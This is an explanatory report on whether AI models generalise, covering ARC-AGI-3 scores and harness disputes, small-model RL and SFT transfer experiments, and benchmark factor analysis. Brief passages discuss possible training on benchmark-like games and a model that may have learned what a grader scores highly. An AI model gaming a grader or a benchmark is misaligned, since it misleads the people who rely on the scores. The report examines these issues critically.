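Later results exist, but none extends this table. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news article on results released on 4 December, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with OpenAI's memory features on. The research group Tufa Labs won that year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. Competitors may build systems specially for these games, so the winning score is weaker evidence of how a general-purpose model copes with something new.

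The companies may have trained their models on games of this type. ARC Prize released three preview games in July 2025, and a developer could have produced thousands of imitations. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that something similar, deliberate or not, had happened with ARC Prize's two earlier benchmarks, which used static grid puzzles. During a test on one of them, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the colours by the benchmark's usual numbering, which was not in the prompt. The private ARC-AGI-3 games differ from the public ones partly to make such training less useful. But the two sets share a grid, controls and a style of design, and a model could practise on those. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the rise in scores such training explains.

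### How the models failed in May

When the scores were still below half a per cent, ARC Prize studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on the public games (*Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*). Staff wrote a correct strategy for each game, coding agents compared the models' written reasoning with it, and a person checked the agents' findings.

The most common failure was to notice what an action did without working out what it was for. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a target pattern. By its fourth action, Opus 4.7 had noted that one key turned the container, and by its sixth, that another key poured or dipped paint. It never combined the two actions, and it scored 0%.

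The models also mistook the games for familiar ones. They interpreted new mechanics as those of Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban or Pong, then wasted actions testing rules that did not apply. GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as Breakout, in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball. Kambhampati's retrieval view predicts this sort of error.

A model could finish a level without understanding it. In ka59, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough that the mistake did not matter. The second level required the player to push shapes into matching outlines. Opus 4.7 decided that it had to click each target to fill it, and it never recovered from that error.

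Opus 4.7 tended to settle on one theory and act on it, right or wrong, while GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea and then drop it. In ar25, a game about mirror images, GPT-5.5 identified the mirroring but, instead of acting on it, went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

The analysis gives no counts for the different failures. GPT-5.5's reasoning came from separate runs in which ARC Prize prompted it to describe its interpretation of the game, which may have changed how it played. The maze experiments also showed that a model's written reasoning does not always produce its answer. In ka59, at least, both the model's moves and its written reasoning fit the diagnosis.

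### Astra's two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a compact shorthand that Astra made up as it played, using examples from its September notes. For example, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" records planned changes to two mechanisms, in order. The notes list objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans, so Astra was writing down the sort of working model that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had failed to build.

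Whether it could keep that model in memory depended on the harness. An LLM retains nothing from one request to the next unless the surrounding software sends it back. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only what the LLM writes in its visible notes and discards the hidden reasoning behind each move. The alternative, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter harness, also preserves the hidden reasoning, and compacts the older parts of the conversation when it gets too long.

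| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With its reasoning preserved, Astra did almost equally well at every setting. It was also cheaper to run this way, with the 99.9% run costing about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used about half as many tokens with the adapter.

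In the standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning. ARC Prize doesn't explain the result. Perhaps, with hidden reasoning turned off, the model did more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. If so, much of what the standard harness measures is how well a model takes notes.

The dispute began before Astra. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objected to GPT-5.6 Sol's official result. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Sol scored 7.8% officially and 38.3% in OpenAI's setup, which retained reasoning and compacted old context. The two scores may cover different games, since the second is nearly five times the first and OpenAI's title claims only a tripling.

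Chollet responded by ruling out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts settings that any customer can use and that nobody developed for ARC-AGI-3, as long as ARC Prize reports them along with the cost. He acknowledged that this creates a "potential parity issue" between companies. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses.

On that reasoning, 99.9% is the better guide to what a customer's agent could do with these games. The memory features contain nothing about the games, and a customer would have no reason to leave them off. But 99.9% is a bad number for comparisons. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports, including TNW's, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still an eightfold increase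 in two months.

ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient than AI for longer. It thought a model might finish a game but would need far more exploration than a person. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But the cheapest adapter run cost about $315 a game, averaged over 55 games, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

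### Harnesses with the answers built in

A harness made for particular games can raise scores much more easily, but the gains may not carry over to other games. Before launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses for three public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33). It then tested the harnesses on the other public games, which the researchers had not seen. In a variant of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. In bp35, the model scored 0% with and without the harness.

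*ARC-AGI-3* overstates how clearly this example shows that gains on games the builders knew do not transfer to games they did not know. Neither tr87 nor bp35 was among the three target games, and the harness carried over to tr87 but failed on bp35. Bp35 is also much harder for people, with 2 of 14 finishing it compared with 6 of 12 for tr87. The two results do show that a single impressive result with a custom harness is a poor guide to performance on the next game.

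A clearer case is a demonstration harness into which ARC Prize put as much human knowledge of the games as possible. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists it at 95.3% on the public games, a score that Chollet's developer-aware standard would exclude. An adapted version of OpenClaw, a harness with memory and code tools, scored 5.2% in May.

Some newer harnesses give the agent a method instead of a strategy. In Zeng and colleagues' harness, Schema, the agent writes a small program that predicts what each action will do. The harness checks the program against everything that has happened so far, uses it to search for a plan, and stops the plan as soon as a prediction fails. On the public games, four model configurations scored between 1.2% and 20.2% in the basic harness and between 86.1% and 99.2% with Schema. Much of the gain came from ordinary coding tools, which let the agent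 keep notes and run code. Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% with those tools alone and 99.2% with Schema.

To see which parts of Schema mattered, Zeng and colleagues removed them one at a time and ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest public games:

| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| No checking of the program against past moves | 62.3% |
| No search for plans | 59.2% |
| Rules written in prose instead of code | 58.8% |
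| No stopping when a prediction fails | 52.4% |

Removing the automatic stop reduced performance the most. In the game ls20, the agent wrongly assumed that it could reuse the refuelling stations. Without the stop, it carried on for 42 actions after the game's behaviour first contradicted its program, went back to an empty station and ran out of energy.

Stronger models may need less of this help. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four versions of a coding agent that differed in how they had to record their theory of the game. Using a better model or more reasoning effort often made a bigger difference than changing the version. GPT-5.6 Sol, at maximum effort, finished every public level when it had to maintain only a written description of the rules, and it used 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. But Sol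 was released after the public games, and Rodionov cautions that these results show only that agents have mastered the public set. The same caution applies to Schema's scores.

### Is perception the real limit?

Models in the standard harness receive each frame as a text table of 4,096 numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) argues that this format is the main problem, because models can plan well enough but cannot make out the shapes. If so, low scores would be weak evidence of poor reasoning, and presenting the frames more clearly would raise most of them.

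In the key experiment, from October 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro played the first level of ls20 with the screen presented in different ways. It failed after 200 to 300 actions when given the screen as raw numbers, but finished in 12 to 24 when given a picture. It needed 6 when it had a picture, a description of the layout and the ability to run code, compared with about 10 for a person. The differences are large, but they come from one trial per condition on one easy level.

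On a harder level of ls20, the model failed with screenshots alone but finished in 6 actions when it also had a briefing. This doesn't isolate perception, because the briefing explained what the objects were for and how the game worked, which the agent has to discover in the modelling part of the test. Banwait's main category of error, "perceptual misinduction", also mixes perception with modelling, since it covers wrong beliefs about what an object does as well as what it is. Banwait attributes 72% of the score lost on games where the agent got stuck to this category. ARC Prize would probably have counted many of those errors as failures to build a model of the game.

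Banwait's larger test gives the claim little support. The agent, running on the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, played all 25 public games with and without an automatic briefing on the objects and their positions. It scored 63.5% with the briefing and 59.4% without it. The agent could analyse the grid with its own code in both runs, which may have made the briefing partly redundant, but a factor that governs performance should change the score by more than four points.

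Results from other models also count against perception as the explanation. Astra received the same frames in both harnesses, and preserving its reasoning was enough to raise its score at maximum effort from 62.7% to 98.6%. Schema lost almost 14 points when Zeng and colleagues removed its search for plans without changing the display. *ARC-AGI-3* makes a similar argument from Opus 4.6's score of 97.1%, but the Duke harness let the model process frames with code, which may also have improved its view of the game.

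Some models, possibly including Gemini 3.1 Pro, probably perform worse when a game is shown as raw numbers, so supplying a picture would help testers measure planning. For the strongest models, though, memory and planning seem to matter more than the display.

Banwait's agent also shows the risk of relying on scores from public games. It scored 16.53 on the competition's hidden games, about a quarter of its public result. The hidden games are harder, and the agent had nine hours on a single graphics card to play them all, so the lower score can't be attributed to unfamiliarity alone.

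### What the games leave out

ARC Prize is "not claiming that it is AGI". Mike Knoop, the foundation's other co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", as TNW reported. The foundation's reservations concern the games more than the model. The games are tightly bounded, have fixed goals and are deterministic, meaning that an action always has the same effect in the same situation. Every level has a solution, and the game shows when a player has solved it. Players can also restart a level, so a mistake only lowers their score. An agent asked to improve a company's hiring process has none of these assurances.

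Astra's ability extends to at least one other style of game. DiG-bench, released in August 2026, also hides its rules and goals, but shows the player short strings of characters instead of a coloured grid. Zeng and colleagues ran Astra on its 21 public games with a basic harness. Astra won 11 at medium effort, 16 at high and 19 at maximum. Practice with coloured grids is therefore a less likely explanation for Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score, but the two benchmarks are similar enough that training on one might help with the other.

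There is less evidence of a matching improvement outside games. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, combines results from many benchmarks in its Intelligence Index. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on the version of the index in use when it launched, the same as the model it replaced.

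## Training on one kind of task and testing on another

Outsiders don't know which tasks Astra was trained on, but researchers can choose the training tasks for small open models. They train an agent on one kind of task, test it on others, and compare its scores with those from before the training. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, agents usually improved a great deal on the kind of task they were trained on. Their scores on other tasks sometimes rose and sometimes fell, mostly by much less.

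### How reinforcement learning trains an agent

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks, and the training program makes the behaviour that earned a reward more likely. One popular method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), gives the model several attempts at the same task. It then calculates an advantage for each attempt *i*, based on how its reward R compares with the rest of the group:

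Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R).

Suppose an agent tries four times to buy a blue raincoat for under £40 and succeeds once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the mean is 0.25. The standard deviation is √((0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4), or about 0.433. The successful attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. (Some programs divide by three instead of four when they calculate the standard deviation, which gives 1.5 and −0.5.) The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the actions in the successful attempt more likely and those in the failures less likely.

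Every action in an attempt gets the same advantage, whether or not it helped. If the agent clicked on the first search result without reading it and got lucky, training also reinforces that habit, which may work well enough in this shop but badly everywhere else.

If every attempt in a group fails, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. An agent that succeeds 1% of the time would succeed at least once in only about 8% of groups of eight. RL therefore works best when the model already succeeds at the task occasionally.

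### One model in four environments

In January 2026, Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open Meta model with about eight billion parameters, using GRPO. Each training run used one of four text-based environments, and the model was then tested in the others. WebShop is a simulated online shop where the agent has to find a product that matches a description. In Sokoban, each level has a single box. ALFWorld is a household where the agent does chores with commands such as "open fridge". SciWorld uses similar commands in a science laboratory, but has more tools and longer tasks.

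The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so the researchers prepared two starting versions. They trained the basic version briefly with RL in WebShop. They trained the warmed-up version with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce example solutions. The examples were expert demonstrations from SciWorld and the model's own attempts in ALFWorld and WebShop.

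The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over the later part of training and three repeat runs. Bold marks the environment the model trained in. The basic version stayed near zero in SciWorld, so Liu and colleagues left those results out.

| Starting version | Trained in | WebShop | Sokoban | ALFWorld | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Before training | 34.4 | 12.5 | 25.8 | – |
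| Basic | WebShop | **58.0** | 12.8 | 10.8 | – |
| Basic | Sokoban | 15.0 | **48.5** | 20.5 | – |
| Basic | ALFWorld | 15.2 | 14.0 | **73.0** | – |
| Warmed-up | Before training | 38.3 | 14.1 | 21.9 | 18.0 |
| Warmed-up | WebShop | **67.0** | 9.0 | 17.0 | 13.8 |
| Warmed-up | Sokoban | 34.0 | **49.8** | 20.0 | 13.0 |
| Warmed-up | ALFWorld | 30.5 | 9.8 | **82.5** | 10.0 |
| Warmed-up | SciWorld | 35.8 | 12.0 | 19.8 | **38.2** |

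Training made the model much better in the environment it practised in and usually worse elsewhere. Of the 18 scores in other environments, 16 fell and two rose slightly. When Liu and colleagues call one environment better for generalisation than another, they mostly mean that training there lowered scores elsewhere by less.

### Why some training did less damage

They found two properties that were associated with smaller losses. The first, state information richness, is the amount of text the agent has to process at each step, measured in characters. The second, planning complexity, is how hard it is to plan a way to the goal. They estimated it from the average length of an attempt, counting every failure as the maximum of 50 steps.

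| Training environment | Characters per observation | Steps per attempt | Average loss elsewhere, warmed-up version |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 2.2 points |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 3.7 points |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 4.7 points |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 6.7 points |

The two environments that did the least damage had both a lot of text and long attempts. This makes some sense, because an agent that has to pick out the relevant facts and plan many steps ahead is practising skills that other tasks also require. But four environments are very few for finding a pattern with two variables. ALFWorld's attempts were only slightly shorter than SciWorld's, and an attempt can run to 50 steps for reasons unrelated to planning. Liu and colleagues call this evidence "indicative rather than conclusive".

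A simpler explanation is that the more a model learns in one environment, the more it forgets elsewhere. Training in ALFWorld produced the largest gain and the largest losses, while training in SciWorld produced the smallest of each. To test this explanation, Liu and colleagues trained the warmed-up model for longer in Sokoban, until it had gained about 68 points there. Its average loss elsewhere rose from 3.7 points to 4.7, the same as after training in WebShop and still less than after training in ALFWorld. Longer training in SciWorld nearly doubled the average loss, from 2.2 points to 4.0. The amount learned therefore seems to explain only part of the difference in forgetting between environments.

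The realism of the training environments didn't explain the differences. ALFWorld resembles SciWorld more than the other environments do, since both involve moving objects around rooms with typed commands. Yet training on ALFWorld produced the lowest SciWorld score, 10.0%, compared with 13.0% after Sokoban and 13.8% after WebShop. A developer therefore can't assume that a realistic office simulation will prepare an agent for other office work better than a grid puzzle would.

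### Distractors, thinking and earlier training

To test the effect of richness directly, Liu and colleagues added irrelevant text to the observations in half of the training attempts. An agent in a kitchen might read that the wall was blue, or that a monitor showed a page from a shopping site. The tasks, actions and rewards stayed the same.

Adding distractors raised 11 of the 15 scores in other environments, lowered three and left one unchanged. The largest gain was for the basic version trained in Sokoban, whose WebShop score went from 15.0% without distractors to 24.8% with them. However, the distractors mainly reduced the losses from RL, as only one of the 15 scores ended up higher than before any RL. That was the ALFWorld score of the warmed-up version trained in WebShop, which rose from 21.9% to 25.8%.

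This is stronger evidence than the comparison of four environments, because the researchers changed one thing and kept the rest the same. It still doesn't show that the amount of text was what mattered. The irrelevant text also varied between attempts, and variety alone might stop a model from relying on the exact form of its observations. Adding the same irrelevant text every time would help separate the two explanations.

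Step-by-step thinking had a larger effect in some cases. In the main runs, the model wrote out its reasoning before each action. When Liu and colleagues turned this off, the basic version trained in ALFWorld scored slightly higher there (77.0% instead of 73.0%), but its WebShop score fell from 15.2% to 0.8%. The warmed-up version's WebShop score fell from 30.5% to 1.0%. They suggest that a model that acts without reasoning learns shortcuts that only work in its training environment.

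The models also could not use thinking during the tests, so some of the loss may come from attempting a new task without reasoning. But thinking did not always help. After training in WebShop, both versions did better at Sokoban without thinking (17.8% against 12.8% for the basic version, and 12.5% against 9.0% for the warmed-up one).

Earlier SFT protected the skills it covered. Sokoban training cut the basic version's WebShop score from 34.4% to 15.0%, but the warmed-up version, which had seen WebShop examples during SFT, dropped only from 38.3% to 34.0%. Those examples were the model's own attempts, including failures, so exposure to the environment may be enough for some protection.

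The protection did not extend to Sokoban, which the SFT examples left out. The basic version kept its Sokoban score after training in WebShop or ALFWorld, while the warmed-up version's fell from 14.1% to 9.0% and 9.8%. A company that knows what its agent will be doing can include those tasks in the SFT examples, but otherwise SFT on a narrow set of tasks may hurt performance on the tasks left out.

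### A similar experiment with small gains

In March 2026, Xi, Guo and colleagues ran a similar experiment in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* and found that training in one environment raised average scores in others. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters in one of five environments, including WebShop and ALFWorld. The 3-billion-parameter model gained an average of 51 points in the environment where it trained and 3.3 points in the others. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 41 and 3.4 points.

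The two studies' results conflict even for the same pair of environments. After ALFWorld training, the 7B model's WebShop score rose from 28.6 to 34.3, while both of Liu and colleagues' versions got worse at WebShop. One possible reason is that Liu and colleagues' basic version had only just started to learn WebShop, and new training can easily disrupt a half-learned skill. In a follow-up by Xi and colleagues, a model that had trained thoroughly in WebShop scored almost the same there after training in a crafting game (86.3, down from 86.5). The studies also used different model families, and Xi and colleagues' version of WebShop gives partial credit. Neither study tests which of these differences matters.

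Some individual scores also rose or fell by large amounts, which the averages don't show. Training on a question-answering task with a search engine raised the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, probably because both tasks reward precise searches. Training in BabyAI, a simple grid world, instead lowered it to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step and WebShop doesn't, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on the list.

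### Ten planning domains and two new ones

In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (January 2026), Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues report the most striking failure to transfer. They used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, on 40,000 examples of PDDL puzzles from ten planning domains, including Blocksworld. Each example consisted of a domain, a problem and a valid plan. The model then produced valid plans for 82.9% of 1,000 new problems from the same domains, but for none of the 500 problems from two domains it had not trained on, Rover and Briefcase.

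The plans that failed were mostly well formed. The model used the right kinds of object with each action and seldom broke an action's preconditions. But the plans looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. The model seems to have learned to write valid actions in an unfamiliar domain, but not to choose the useful ones.

Belcamino and colleagues tried three changes to find out what the model had learned. In one, they gave each problem its own set of meaningless names, in both training and testing. This lowered the score on the familiar domains to 71.4%. The change removed both the names' meaning and their repetition across problems, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of losing meaning.

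Another change kept the plans the same but removed formatting (the step numbers, brackets and end marker), and the score fell to 72.2%. Most of the drop came from two domains, including Blocksworld, which fell from 90% to 4%. The Blocksworld score also went from 96% to 50% and back to 90% over three rounds of ordinary training. Each condition had only one run, so some of these swings may be due to chance.

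The last variant added RL after one round of SFT, with rewards from the plan checker VAL. A valid plan earned 1 point and a legal plan that missed the goal earned 0.1. This let the model find its own plans instead of copying those of a conventional planner. It scored 78.1% on the familiar domains and, like the other variants, 0% on the new ones.

These results fit Kambhampati's view that fine-tuning on planning problems turns planning into retrieval, but they do not establish it for LLMs in general. Belcamino and colleagues suggest that transferable planning skills may require a larger model or many more than ten domains, but they tested neither.

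### Training in a general computer environment

In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) got much better results by training models to use a computer. Each model worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer where it could run commands and edit files. The RL tasks were questions about documents such as news articles, fiction and academic tests. The researchers stored the documents as files, sometimes among irrelevant ones, so the model had to find the right material before it could answer.

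They trained a general model with 4 billion parameters and a coding model with 30 billion, then tested both in the sandbox on other subjects (scores in per cent):

| Test | 4B before | 4B after | 30B before | 30B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 32.5 | 53.3 | 41.5 | 42.7 |
| Physics | 25.6 | 30.3 | 28.9 | 29.3 |
| Chemistry | 49.3 | 63.3 | 54.0 | 56.7 |
| Biomedicine | 9.4 | 13.2 | 18.2 | 17.6 |
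| Long documents | 10.5 | 17.6 | 23.9 | 36.1 |
| Following instructions | 29.0 | 38.7 | 40.3 | 38.0 |
| Software engineering | 11.2 | 12.8 | 45.0 | 48.0 |

The small model improved in every domain in the sandbox, but the larger one got slightly worse at biomedicine and at following instructions, although Cheng and colleagues write that performance improved across all domains. These drops were about three questions out of 500 and seven out of 300, so they may be noise, as may some of the larger model's smallest gains.

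The small model's gain of 21 points in mathematics overstates its improvement, because it started out using the sandbox badly. Before training, it scored 32.5% with the sandbox and 46.0% when it answered directly. It took nearly 24 turns per task in the sandbox, compared with seven after training, and seldom ran anything useful. A fairer comparison is with the better of its two original scores, which gives a gain of about seven points in mathematics and between three and seven in the other subjects apart from software engineering. These are still solid improvements for a model that practised on none of the test subjects.

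In this study, the subject changed between training and testing but the tools stayed the same, so in every test the model could reuse what it had learned about reading files and running code. Liu and colleagues' agents faced a new set of actions each time, so the two results are compatible. A business whose agents do all their work through a terminal should therefore expect more transfer than one whose agents move between unrelated systems.

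Some of the improvement carried over to answering without the computer, where the small model's mathematics score rose from 46.0% to 51.0%. Its physics score barely changed, and its score for following instructions stayed the same. Cheng and colleagues found that the model's written answers now contained more checks of its own work, which might explain the gain in mathematics.

They also varied the small model's training material. Training with the documents in the prompt gave a mathematics score of 37.7% in the sandbox, compared with 53.3% when the same documents were in files. Having to search for information apparently taught the model something useful, which fits Liu and colleagues' idea about rich observations. Training on software engineering gave the best software score, 17.4%, but lowered the physics score from 25.6% to 21.2%.

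*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) also reports transfer between tools, in a model with 35 billion parameters. The model had to predict how a computer would respond to an action, instead of choosing the action. RL on terminal commands alone raised its score from 32.8 to 47.0 on predicting terminal responses, and from 20.2 to 32.0 on predicting search results. The gains in other domains appeared within the first ten training steps, so the model may partly have learned what kind of prediction the grader scores highly. These scores do not show whether better predictions would make the model a better agent.

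### From mathematics to other subjects

The choice between SFT and RL also affects transfer. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics in both ways. For SFT, the model learned to reproduce correct solutions written by a larger model. For RL, it wrote its own solutions and earned a reward when the final answer was right. The problems were the same. These are the scores in per cent:

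| Test | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Questions about planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Healthcare exam questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Tasks with little reasoning (average of four tests) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Both methods worked well for mathematics, but SFT seriously harmed performance on other tasks. For example, the model's score on a test of following instructions fell from 69.2% to 42.3% after SFT, but was 70.0% after RL. Huan and colleagues show that RL also changed the model's choice of words much less. When they asked for a resignation email with a title in double angle brackets, the RL model's text differed noticeably from what the original model was likely to write at only 14 words or word fragments. The SFT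 model's text differed at 158, including many uses of "Wait" and "Alternatively", which are useful in a hard proof but not in a short email.

Planning was an exception, with SFT slightly ahead. Scores rose from 10.7% to over 65% under both methods, but probably not because skill in mathematics transferred to planning. Huan and colleagues also trained a model on solutions that the larger model had written with its long reasoning turned off. That model's average in mathematics rose by less than five points, yet it scored 69.3% on the planning test. It should have gained much less if better mathematical reasoning caused the improvement in planning. A likelier explanation is that the base model had little practice at answering questions in the expected form, and any of the three kinds of training taught it to do so.

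RL's advantage over SFT in the study may also depend partly on who wrote the training text, since the SFT model learned from another model's writing and the RL model from its own. The study found that RL on mathematics did little harm to other skills. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, however, RL in a single agent environment did a lot of harm, while SFT that included the model's own attempts made its skills in those environments more durable. RL therefore can't be assumed to be safe for generalisation in itself.

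### What small models can tell us about large ones

Small-model experiments can show what caused a change. Liu and colleagues could train two copies of the same model, add distractors for only one of them and attribute a consistent difference to the distractors. When a frontier model does better than its predecessor on unfamiliar tasks, its developer may have changed the size, the pretraining text, the RL environments and the harness at once. Outsiders rarely learn the details, so they can't tell which change helped.

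This control covers only the researchers' own training. Rover problems may well have been in Qwen3-1.7B's original training data, since the domain has been public for many years. If so, its score of zero is stronger evidence against generalisation. Prior exposure can also help transfer. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a study of RL environments, reports strong transfer for mathematics, code and science but very little for abstract logic, and attributes the difference to how much of each was in the pretraining data.

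Predicting large models' results from small ones is risky, because the effect of training can shrink or reverse with even a modest increase in size. Training on BabyAI raised the WebShop score of Xi and colleagues' 3B model from 15.3 to 28.4 but sharply lowered that of their 7B model. In the sandbox study, the 4B model gained 21 points in mathematics and the 30B model gained about one from the same training. These effects may therefore not hold for a frontier model, which is far larger and has trained in many more environments.

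Frontier models have already done things the smallest models in these studies could not. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, has solved disguised planning tasks. To find out whether more varied training produces planning skills that transfer, a developer would have to train copies of one large model, each on more planning domains than the last, and test them all on domains none had seen.

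## Whether scores on different tests reflect one ability

Outsiders can't run controlled training experiments on commercial models, but they have thousands of published test scores. If models that do well on one kind of test also do well on unrelated kinds, a single general ability may explain all the scores, and an agent with that ability should also handle new tasks. Scores on different tests are correlated, but they would also be correlated if developers trained their models separately for each test.

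### The argument from correlation

Here are some invented scores, in per cent:

| Model | Coding | Law exam | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| B | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| C | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| D | 60 | 45 | 35 |

One number per model (30, 50 and 70) is enough to reproduce all the scores of models A, B and C in the table, because each model scores 10 points above its number in law and 10 below it in coding. Statisticians call such a number a factor. If a new model followed the same pattern and scored 50% in coding, it would score 70% in law. Model D breaks the pattern because it matches C in coding but scores 35 points lower on the other two tests. The more models there are like D, the less accurately a single factor summarises the scores.

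Real models look more like A, B and C. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, checked whether different benchmarks rank models in the same order. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

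Part of the agreement between benchmark scores comes from comparing old models with new ones. Some benchmarks cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those in much the same order. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary correlate in a school because older pupils tend to have bigger feet and know more words. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering only recent models may agree less.

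### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) takes the idea of a single factor and turns it into a score. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines 41 benchmarks. It uses item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

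where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, which determines how sharply scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI, for example, are equally difficult (D = 145.4) but have slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should get 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. At 150, it should get 59% and 72%.

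A program fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to the published scores at once. No model has to take every test. If one model has taken tests X and Y and another has taken Y and Z, their results on Y put X and Z on the same scale. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, since scores near the floor or ceiling are weak evidence of how capable a model is.

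The formula gives each model only one capability, so the ECI assumes a general factor and can't show how many abilities there are. The formula reproduces most of the actual scores well, which is evidence for the factor. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that a specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field, as model D would.

### The second component

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for further abilities. This method finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second, uncorrelated sum that captures the most remaining variation, and so on.

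The first component accounted for about half the variation. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 to 0.30, so a model scores highly on it by doing well across the tests. The second component was only slightly larger than chance would produce. It had positive weights for agent tasks, such as operating a desktop computer, and negative weights for vision tests and the hardest mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

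The second component is weak evidence, but it matters because it separates agent tasks from other tests. The first component may also look stronger than it is. Many models lacked scores on some tests, and Epoch AI filled each gap with an estimate based on the most similar cases, which could make the scores look more consistent than they are.

Other researchers have found different numbers of factors. The ADeLe Team, which has developed a rival method, notes that one study from 2023 found three and another found only one. It attributes the difference to the choice of models and tests. Factor analysis detects only abilities on which the models differ. If every model in the sample makes no grammatical errors, or if none can keep track of a month-long project, that ability will not appear as a factor, however important it is.

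### What could produce a common factor

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and developers have to work on each one. They do so because customers want models that can do many things, so benchmark scores look roughly the same in both worlds.

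A correlation between test scores across models doesn't show that skill at one task transfers to another within any one model. Hospitals with good heart surgery tend to have good children's wards because large, rich hospitals can afford both, but hiring another heart surgeon doesn't improve the children's ward. Similarly, a company with a large budget can buy training material for mathematics, law and coding. Its models will beat a poorer company's models at all three, even if practice in law never improves a model's mathematics.

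Epoch AI counts Claudiness as a little evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models turned out not to be exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI gives more weight to the heavy spending on specialised training environments, which would be less necessary if skills transferred freely, though it acknowledges that such training might transfer well. The controlled experiments on small models also support the contingent world, since gains on other tasks were mostly much smaller than gains on the trained task.

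GPT-6 Astra's large gain on ARC-AGI-3, with no matching rise on Artificial Analysis's combined index, is also easier to explain if the two scores don't reflect one ability. If they did, the index should have risen too, unless its tests had little room left to show improvement.

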